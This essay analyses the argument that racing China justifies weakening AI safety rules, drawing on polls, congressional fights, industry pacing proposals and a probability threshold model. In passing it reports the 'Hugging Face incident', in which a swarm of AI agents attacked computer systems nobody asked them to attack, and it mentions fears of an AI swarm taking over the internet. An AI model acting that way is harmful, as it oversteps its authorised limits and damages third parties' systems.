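The best-known sentence in the order is "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." This is hard to deny, since nobody favours cumbersome rules. But Trump used it to justify action against state AI laws in general. His argument depends on a stronger claim, that American companies will lose unless the government removes many of those laws, and that better-designed state laws would not be enough.

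House Speaker Mike Johnson went further that September. He said that America could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The first claim may well be right, but it doesn't support the second, because a government that rejects a moratorium can still require tests, disclosure or audits.

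Alvin Wang Graylin describes the usual reasoning on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*: America has to run as fast as possible because China won't slow down even if America does. He calls this "complete BS". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, grants that heavy-handed rules can damage a fast-moving field. But it rejects the idea that regulation would amount to unilateral disarmament, because China already requires a security assessment before companies offer AI services to the public.

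The administration's policies allow for more safety measures than its slogans suggest. Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it accepts that there should be some standard. The White House also lists research on controlling AI, a system for evaluating models and investment in biosecurity among the steps for winning the race. Its officials therefore seem to think that some safety measures are compatible with winning, or even help. When they oppose a particular measure, they still have to explain why that one would get in the way of winning.

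### The language of survival

*Securitization theory*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. In a *securitizing move*, a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something the audience values, such as the state, and that this justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. People then stop arguing over costs and evidence and treat the matter as an emergency. A government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, and the theory can't be used to tell which it is.

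The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a clear securitizing move in 2024. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, according to Transformer. He argued that democracies might not survive if China built the most powerful AI first, so the usual objections about money and risk should not delay the work. Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought SB 1047, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Under this framing, hardly any safety measure can be justified, because it would have to be worth more than national survival.

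Emergencies usually give governments extra powers, and export controls on chips are an example. Opponents of safety measures also use the language of emergency, but to ask for fewer rules on companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival".

Many safety advocates also make a securitizing move when they warn that AI could kill everyone. The AI Now Institute complains that such warnings make AI systems seem all-powerful, which strengthens the case for keeping them out of Chinese hands. A legislator may therefore hear both that slowing down would doom America and that failing to slow down would doom humanity. Security language can't settle that dispute, so the legislator has to go back to comparing probabilities.

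Audiences can also reject the race argument. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against barring states from regulating AI, as Dorsey (2025) recalls in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

### When doubt counts as help to the rival

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI rules at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". His reasoning is that China would like America to regulate AI, so Americans who propose regulation serve China whatever their motives.

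Rivals can both gain from the same rule. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both wanted a hotline between Washington and Moscow. A Chinese influence campaign, if there were one, wouldn't make the case for regulation wrong either. In practice, accusing critics of helping China means they have to prove their loyalty before anyone considers their evidence.

Critics with no link to China can get this treatment too. Trump attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces." When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the end of the world, David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said he had coordinated with nonprofit groups that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own.

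### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tries to turn this talk into a testable argument. He calls it the *Regulation Sacrifice*, the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so governments should win first and regulate later. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks what else must be true for this belief to hold. First, a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead. Second, safety rules must cause enough delay to matter, which Abiri confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. Third, the security gained by winning the race must exceed the dangers of releasing AI with few safeguards.

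Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He answers the first by noting that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He answers the second mostly with evidence from other industries. For example, American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a series of reforms, while approvals rose. He answers the third by arguing that powerful models soon leak or get copied, so a country that races without safeguards ends up arming its adversaries.

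The three assumptions are the most useful part of the article, because they put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to drop a safety measure in the name of the race. The rebuttals are weaker. Hardly anyone would openly defend the view that a month of speed outweighs *any* reduction in risk, so refuting it doesn't answer the milder argument that a particular rule's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The drug example shows that a regulator can get faster, but not that companies develop drugs faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri admits that one set of American banking rules cost the industry over $50 billion a year. And if leads disappear within months, China might overtake America just as quickly, which supporters of the race argument would take as a reason to hurry.

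Abiri is also careless with some of his evidence. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama-3 model leaked within days, but the news story he cites dates from March 2023 and is about an earlier Llama model. He applies a double standard of his own, too. He demands proof that racing brings security, but states that deregulation "guarantees" that people will deploy AGI systems they cannot control, a guarantee nobody has evidence for.

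Abiri sees a milder version of the same reasoning in China. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict content rules.

### What senators and witnesses said in 2023 and 2024

Most examples of race talk come from people who picked them to make a point. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) more systematically examines all six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which contain about 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped these into themes.

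Industry witnesses often said, and senators repeated, that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are advancing American values. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

Some claims lost their qualifications when senators repeated them. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Talk of inevitability also removed some options from consideration, because a senator who believes a pause won't happen doesn't need to ask whether it would be a good idea. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

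The race argument reconciles two descriptions of AI that Leach finds contradictory. Witnesses called it unstoppable, but also so fragile that regulation could stall it. Even if somebody is certain to build powerful AI, American rules might still determine whether an American company does. Opponents of regulation have also used China both as an example of too much regulation and as a competitor with too little, which is harder to reconcile. Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators not to adopt the kind of regulations that China had put in place. Sacks later defended the repeal of Biden's rules on the grounds that China would not restrain its own companies.

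The study has several limits. Leach coded the testimony alone and does not report how often each theme appeared, so readers can't tell whether the quotations are typical. The article gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Leach also set out to look for industry influence, and the method can't show whether senators learned these beliefs from the witnesses or already held them. One of the examples of AI nationalism is a counterexample, because Dally told senators to balance national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". The hearings also took place before 2025, when the White House adopted the race argument against safety measures as policy.

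### For and against selling chips to China

Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there. Sacks sides with Nvidia, arguing that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own. The Trump administration has acted on both views, blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversing that decision in July.

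If the race is a reason both to sell the chips and to ban them, it can't settle which to do. The disagreement is over whether a ban would hold back Chinese AI more than it would help Chinese chipmakers, and people could answer that question without mentioning a race.

Race framing can guide policy even when people who accept it disagree about what to do. Two generals who both want to win a war may disagree about where to attack, but their shared goal still rules out surrender and limits the argument to how to win. Similarly, under the race framing, policymakers should judge chip sales by their effect on America's position, and not just by Nvidia's revenue.

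The reply works only if both sides have the same goal, and here they may not. Anthropic is mainly concerned with who has the most capable models. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and if the race is not to AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China. "Winning" can therefore mean two different things, and pursuing one can conflict with pursuing the other. Leamer is somewhere in between. He accuses Anthropic of using export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to get the regulation it wants, but he supports tighter enforcement against chip smuggling.

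The chip dispute is still healthier than most arguments about safety measures. Since both sides say they want to beat China, neither can win by accusing the other of not caring, and each has to explain how its policy would affect the lead. Opponents of a safety measure often don't explain this, and it is reasonable to ask them how a particular test or audit would let China get ahead.

### Safety advocates who want to win the race

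Senator Chris Murphy called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make America lose to China, according to Axios. He then argued that America needs regulation to beat China. He also said that the only value guiding the AI industry was "the pursuit of profit". This is another way to dismiss an argument because of who makes it.

Dorsey argues along similar lines but gives more evidence. Dorsey defines victory as getting people to use AI, and reports that 83% of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. Dorsey argues that China's government can order people to use AI, so America has to earn their trust. In one survey, 81% said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. Dorsey therefore sets a specific goal and explains how a safety measure would help America reach it, but doesn't show that the measure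 would work, because people who tell a pollster they would trust AI more may not use it more.

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises another argument for regulation, which is that Chinese progress depends closely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If so, the usual race argument fails at its central step. But whoever makes this claim has to prove it, just as Johnson has to prove his.

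Anthropic has used race framing both when opposing a pause and when calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace but still warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" in Amodei's essay. This is the same double standard as Trump's, although Amodei applies it to China and does not dismiss the risks of AI.

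Safety advocates move the burden in some of the same ways. They presuppose a race, and they sometimes treat the harm from losing it as too obvious to need evidence. But they usually have other reasons for their proposals. Dorsey, for example, also cites chatbots that encouraged self-harm, which would be a reason to regulate them even if China had no AI industry. An advocate who defends a safety measure only as a way to win the race has a weaker position, because they would have to give the measure up if it reduced America's lead even slightly.

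American talk of a race can also move the burden in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

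## Whether the argument persuades the public, legislators and companies

Most Americans agree that there is an AI race and want their country to win it. When pollsters make them choose, though, most prefer safety rules to speed. The argument has had more success with officials, but its results with them are also mixed.

### Experiments on framing

Researchers can test whether race framing changes people's minds by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to this in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of their 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 Americans.

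All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a short news article. In the nationalist version, a National Security Council official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third included the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

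Everyone then rated two proposals. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was for it to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

The nationalist article barely changed people's answers. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but had little effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to the messenger, the wording or chance. According to the study's *Appendix C*, between 12% and 14% of each group gave no opinion on the military proposal, so differences in who answered can't explain the result. Many people also saw no conflict between the proposals. The correlation between answers about the two was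 −0.05, so a person's view of one barely predicted their view of the other.

The experiment tested whether a call to beat China has any further effect on people who have already heard that there is a race, and the effect was small. It could not measure the effect of race framing by itself, because the control group had also heard about an arms race. The proposals were also about military spending and diplomacy, and people answered years before ChatGPT came out. A better test today would be to describe the same safety bill to two random groups, tell only one that the bill might help China, and compare their support.

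*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between invented policies with randomly varied features. They tended to favour safety over innovation. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The researchers did not vary whether people heard about a race, so the experiment did not directly test the race argument.

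The research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety in two rounds in August 2026. Its first script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The second script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This script had a "sizable persuasive effect". The rounds took place weeks apart, while more details of the incident were coming out, so the new script may not account for the whole effect. Still, it seems that safety advocates can meet their burden of proof more easily by describing an incident than by citing authorities.

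### Polls that pose the trade-off

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain its rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Another 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% supported the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

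Gallup also found that about 85% of the people it surveyed agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and that 79% thought it important for the United States to have better AI than other countries.

Gallup's question favoured the rules because it did not mention China and because it asked about *maintaining* rules, which made them the default. The polling firm Change Research removed both advantages in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might lose America its lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred the stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz does not give the size of the majority, so it is unclear how much the mention of China reduced support.

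Even people who want to keep the lead may not think deregulation is the way to keep it. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter rules, asked voters to choose between two approaches to staying ahead of China. AIPI (2025) found that 45% chose export controls and security requirements, 25% chose subsidies and limits on regulation, and 30% were unsure. Republicans answered much like everyone else. However, the question combined subsidies with deregulation, so anyone who wanted only one had no good option.

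Other polls are more encouraging for advocates of the race argument. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. Pew Research Center (2026) used a stricter threshold and found a smaller share. In June 2026, 43% of adults called American leadership extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying so.

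RAND and Pew did not ask what people would give up for the lead, so their polls are evidence only that many Americans accept race framing. The Gallup and Change Research polls are evidence that most reject the race argument. Poll sponsors also have interests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll paid for by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.

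The trade-off questions presuppose that safety rules slow AI down. People who accept this premise and still choose the rules have rejected the race argument. But the pollsters didn't tell them how long the delay would be, and people give up nothing by preferring safety in a poll. Some would probably choose differently if they thought the rules would put America three years behind or give China a military advantage.

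### Preemption in Congress

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Federal preemption of state AI laws is a good test of that claim, because its supporters have often tied it to China.

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win too. Abiri cites the hearing as evidence that both parties use race framing. Later that month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cantwell had fought the ban and Cruz had championed it. He and other supporters voted to remove it once it had clearly lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

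Republican leaders in the House then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws later that month, but only Congress or the courts can override those laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry was still asking for a single national framework and arguing that fifty different sets of state rules would give China an edge.

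So invoking China was not enough to get preemption through Congress. This doesn't prove that senators found the race argument weak. A senator could believe that state laws slow American companies down and still oppose preemption because they thought a ten-year ban was too long or wanted states to be able to protect children. To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers would need to compare preemption with a similar bill that nobody had linked to China.

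The executive branch has also made exceptions to its argument that America must not slow down, delaying two of the country's most advanced models when a specific danger worried officials. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control laws because no AI safety law gave it the power.

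### The super PACs and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants to block state AI rules, faced Public First, which favours tighter rules and whose donors include Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to find that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law.

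The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and the larger network was spending mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised new data centres and feared for their jobs.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI had probably not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

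These results are weak evidence of whether the race argument persuades voters. Candidates talked about AI mostly in connection with jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and voters had many other concerns. Win rates are also weak evidence, because a group that backs candidates in safe seats will usually see them win. The networks' retreat is more informative, since they had strong reasons to find out what worked. If talk of beating China reliably won over undecided voters, Leading the Future would have had less reason to avoid close races. But it may also have wanted to save money or buy goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway.

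### When the companies asked to slow down

AI companies have also used a form of the race argument to justify their decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument was about competitors in general and would apply even if all of them were American.

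By the summer, many people in the industry wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make sure a slowdown would be possible, but weren't asking for one yet. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

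On 12 September Amodei went further. AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
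2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two would now be far more useful, and that companies could take it without giving up America's lead if they coordinated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Altman promised to match the commitment and that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could work together on safety. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slowdown, and Microsoft's Satya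 Nadella indicated agreement.

The heads of companies asked for a slower pace, and officials used the race argument against them. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference. He also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that would help China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). These claims conflict, since each side suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other.

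Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*) because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). But Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. By answering a more drastic proposal, Johnson avoided having to show that outside evaluators or limits on the rate of progress would put China ahead.

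In his best-known reply, which did not rely on competition with China, David Sacks told the companies that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His support for a voluntary slowdown fits badly with the race argument, because if a slowdown would hand the lead to China, it would do so whether the companies chose it or the government required it. Sacks was objecting to government control, and perhaps he doubted that the companies would slow down without it.

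Some commentators gave more specific reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, pointed out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify. Requiring every model to have an owner who can withdraw it would therefore rule out American open-weight models, while people had downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months. This argument is stronger than Trump's because Leavy identifies a requirement and explains how it could lose America users. It also supports exempting open models or adapting the rule for them, and does not apply to evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

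The officials soon softened their position. On 29 September Trump hosted the leaders of the AI industry at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord promising strong internal controls and internal and external review. Johnson now said that "Safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits", according to his office's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He still wanted to keep the edge over China, but thought that companies could do so while accepting more oversight. That month Trump's government had also agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents. The race argument may have helped to keep the accord voluntary, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law before the dispute either. Johnson attributed this to the difficulty of reaching consensus about a fast-changing technology.

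### Whether the call was self-serving

Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation suspected the companies' motives. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) also quotes him complaining that the companies wanted to form a cartel and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that after the Hugging Face incident, making models more reliable was "simply good business".

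In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't trust Amodei to design the rules. He observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from a rule that slows everyone equally, because it keeps its lead and can spend less to maintain it.

Trump also doubted the companies, but he thought strict rules would ruin them, whereas Sacks thought the rules would make them richer. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". At least one of the two men was wrong about the effect, and neither estimated it.

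In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles. Outside evaluators had begun work at the company by then. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He disagrees with Trump about whether a slower pace would lose the race.

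The support of Anthropic's competitors counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that a slowdown would only have frozen Anthropic's lead, because Altman and Musk would then have had good reason to oppose it. It counts less against Sacks's version, in which a slowdown helps all the large companies and hurts smaller ones. Anthropic's own commitment is also weak evidence, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model, and Amodei made holding back a model conditional on others doing the same. A self-interested company would do that, but so would a sincere one that believed pausing alone would achieve nothing.

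## The race argument stated premise by premise

Politicians usually make the race argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it depends on. A few people have explained at length why they fear a Chinese lead, and their reasons are much harder to dismiss.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, published in June 2024, starts with AI that can do AI research. He argued that if each generation of systems builds a better one, progress could become so fast that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). The leader would have superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones, and could use this advantage to defeat even a nuclear power. Marc Andreessen went further, writing that Chinese dominance is the single greatest risk of AI,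 which implies that no harm from moving too fast could be worse.

The fullest statement of the race argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China. Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could do this work instead. It also expects governments to deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Its example is Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

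Dario Amodei stressed the military danger in the same September essay in which he called for a slower pace. He warned that Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies were preventing. Even if those developers avoided disaster, he wrote, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard). He concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

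A lead might also make AI safer. Aschenbrenner thought that the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment. Anthropic expects that a close race would lead companies in both countries to release models with less testing and governments to avoid safety policies "for fear of falling behind". Four months later, Trump and Speaker Johnson gave that fear as their reason for rejecting a slowdown.

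These are arguments for having a lead, and people can protect a lead without weakening safety rules. Anthropic, for example, recommends tighter export controls, more exports of American AI, and action against *distillation attacks*, in which a company uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Anyone who cites the same dangers to oppose a testing rule has to add several more steps to the argument.

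### Six premises

A complete argument from the race with China to dropping a particular safety measure needs all of these premises:

1. The rival seeks the same prize.
2. The rival is close enough to win it.
3. The measure costs enough time to change who leads.
4. Leading brings a lasting advantage.
5. The rival's lead would be worse than the added risk of haste.
6. No enforceable agreement is available that would slow the rival too.

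Each premise can be true while the others are false. China might want superintelligence but be years away from it. Or it might be very close, but a rule that takes American companies two weeks to follow might not be enough for China to overtake them. Researchers can study China's aims, its distance from the American frontier and how much rules delay companies by looking at what has already happened. The last three premises are harder to check because they concern technology nobody has built and agreements nobody has signed.

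Abiri's three assumptions overlap considerably with these premises, but he grants that there is a race and doesn't ask whether an agreement could slow both sides. If China agreed to the same delay as the United States, a safety measure could be slow and expensive without changing who leads.

### How a rival changes the threshold

Without a rival, a safety measure is worth adopting if the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is the cost of a needless measure and *B* is the cost of wrongly rejecting one. A rival makes a needless measure more expensive. Let *L* be the loss if the rival leads, and let *q* be the *chance of changing the leader*, meaning the probability that the delay caused by the measure hands a lasting lead to the rival. A needless measure then has an expected cost of *A* + *qL*, so the measure is worth adopting if

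*p* > (*A* + *qL*)/(*A* + *qL* + *B*).

The table gives the threshold when *A* is 1 and *B* is 100.

| Chance of changing the leader (*q*) | Threshold if *L* = 100 | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.015 | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| 0.02 | 2.9% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 90.9% |

The race argument can therefore justify moving the burden of proof, by an amount that depends on *q*. Suppose that a Chinese lead would be as bad as wrongly rejecting the measure, so that *L* is 100. If the measure were certain to give China the lead, its supporters would have to show that the harm was more likely than not. If the chance were 2%, they would only have to show about a 3% risk of harm. Politicians who say that America can't regulate AI without losing to China talk as if *q* were 1.

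The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A legislator who thinks a Chinese lead would be ten times as bad as the harm a measure protects against needs a risk of almost 14% to support the measure, even if its *q* is only 0.015. That comparison could be reasonable for a costly cyberattack, but it is much harder to defend for human extinction, because hardly anything could be ten times worse.

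These figures hold *B* at 100 after subtracting all the measure's costs, including *qL*. If the harm prevented stays at 101 instead, *B* shrinks as *q* grows. With an *L* of 100 and a *q* of 1, the threshold reaches 100%, so the measure is never worth adopting. At a *q* of 0.02 the two methods give almost the same answer.

Some safety measures could make a Chinese lead less likely. For example, a rule requiring companies to protect their models from theft would make it harder for China to catch up by copying them, so the race argument would support that rule.

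### Estimating the chance of changing the leader

The first four premises can be combined into an estimate of *q*. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that China seeks the same prize. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it is close enough to win. If it is that close, there is a 10% chance that a certain testing rule would cost enough time to change who leads, and if the leader changes, there is a 50% chance that the new lead would last. These numbers are only illustrative. They give

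*q* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015.

If *L* is 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 2.4%. The legislator should now reject the rule if the risk is 2%, but should still support it if the risk is 3%.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true, because the premises are correlated. For instance, if AI can speed up its own development, a short delay is more likely to change the leader and the new lead is more likely to last. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a runaway acceleration. If it happens, the delay has a 40% chance of changing the leader and the new lead has a 90% chance of lasting, compared with 2.5% and 40% otherwise. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the probability of both happening is 8%, not the 5% that comes from multiplying the averages. This raises *q* to 0.024 and the threshold to about 3.3%.

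Multiplying many probabilities can also mislead. If someone splits a claim into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, the claim seems to have only an 11% chance of being true, even if nobody would have doubted it before the split. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Opponents of the race argument could use this method to make *q* look tiny, and opponents of safety measures could do the same to the risk of a catastrophe.

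One check is to estimate *q* directly. A value of 0.015 means that if a thousand countries in America's position adopted the rule, 15 would lose a lasting lead they would otherwise have kept. If that seems far too low or too high, one of the probabilities is probably wrong.

### Whether a lead would last

Those who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually describe two steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's better systems produce still better ones. Then the leader uses those systems to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues list cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that make nuclear deterrence fail, and huge swarms of coordinated drones. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

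Faster progress makes the same lead in time more valuable. Suppose the follower reaches each stage six months after the leader. If AI systems' ability doubles every year, the leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. But the follower is still only six months behind, so the gap in ability will shrink if progress later slows because chips, energy or ideas run short. To make its advantage last, the leader would probably have to use it to stop the follower before the gap shrinks.

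Amadori and colleagues describe how it might do so by forcibly ending every other AI programme, through threats or an attack. The belief that a lead would last therefore includes the political prediction that an American or Chinese leader would be willing to coerce a nuclear power and would succeed.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Over half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

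Bauschard makes a similar point about drones. To dominate others with them, a country needs a good AI model as well as minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units that know how to use drones. China might be ahead in robotics while America is ahead in military software.

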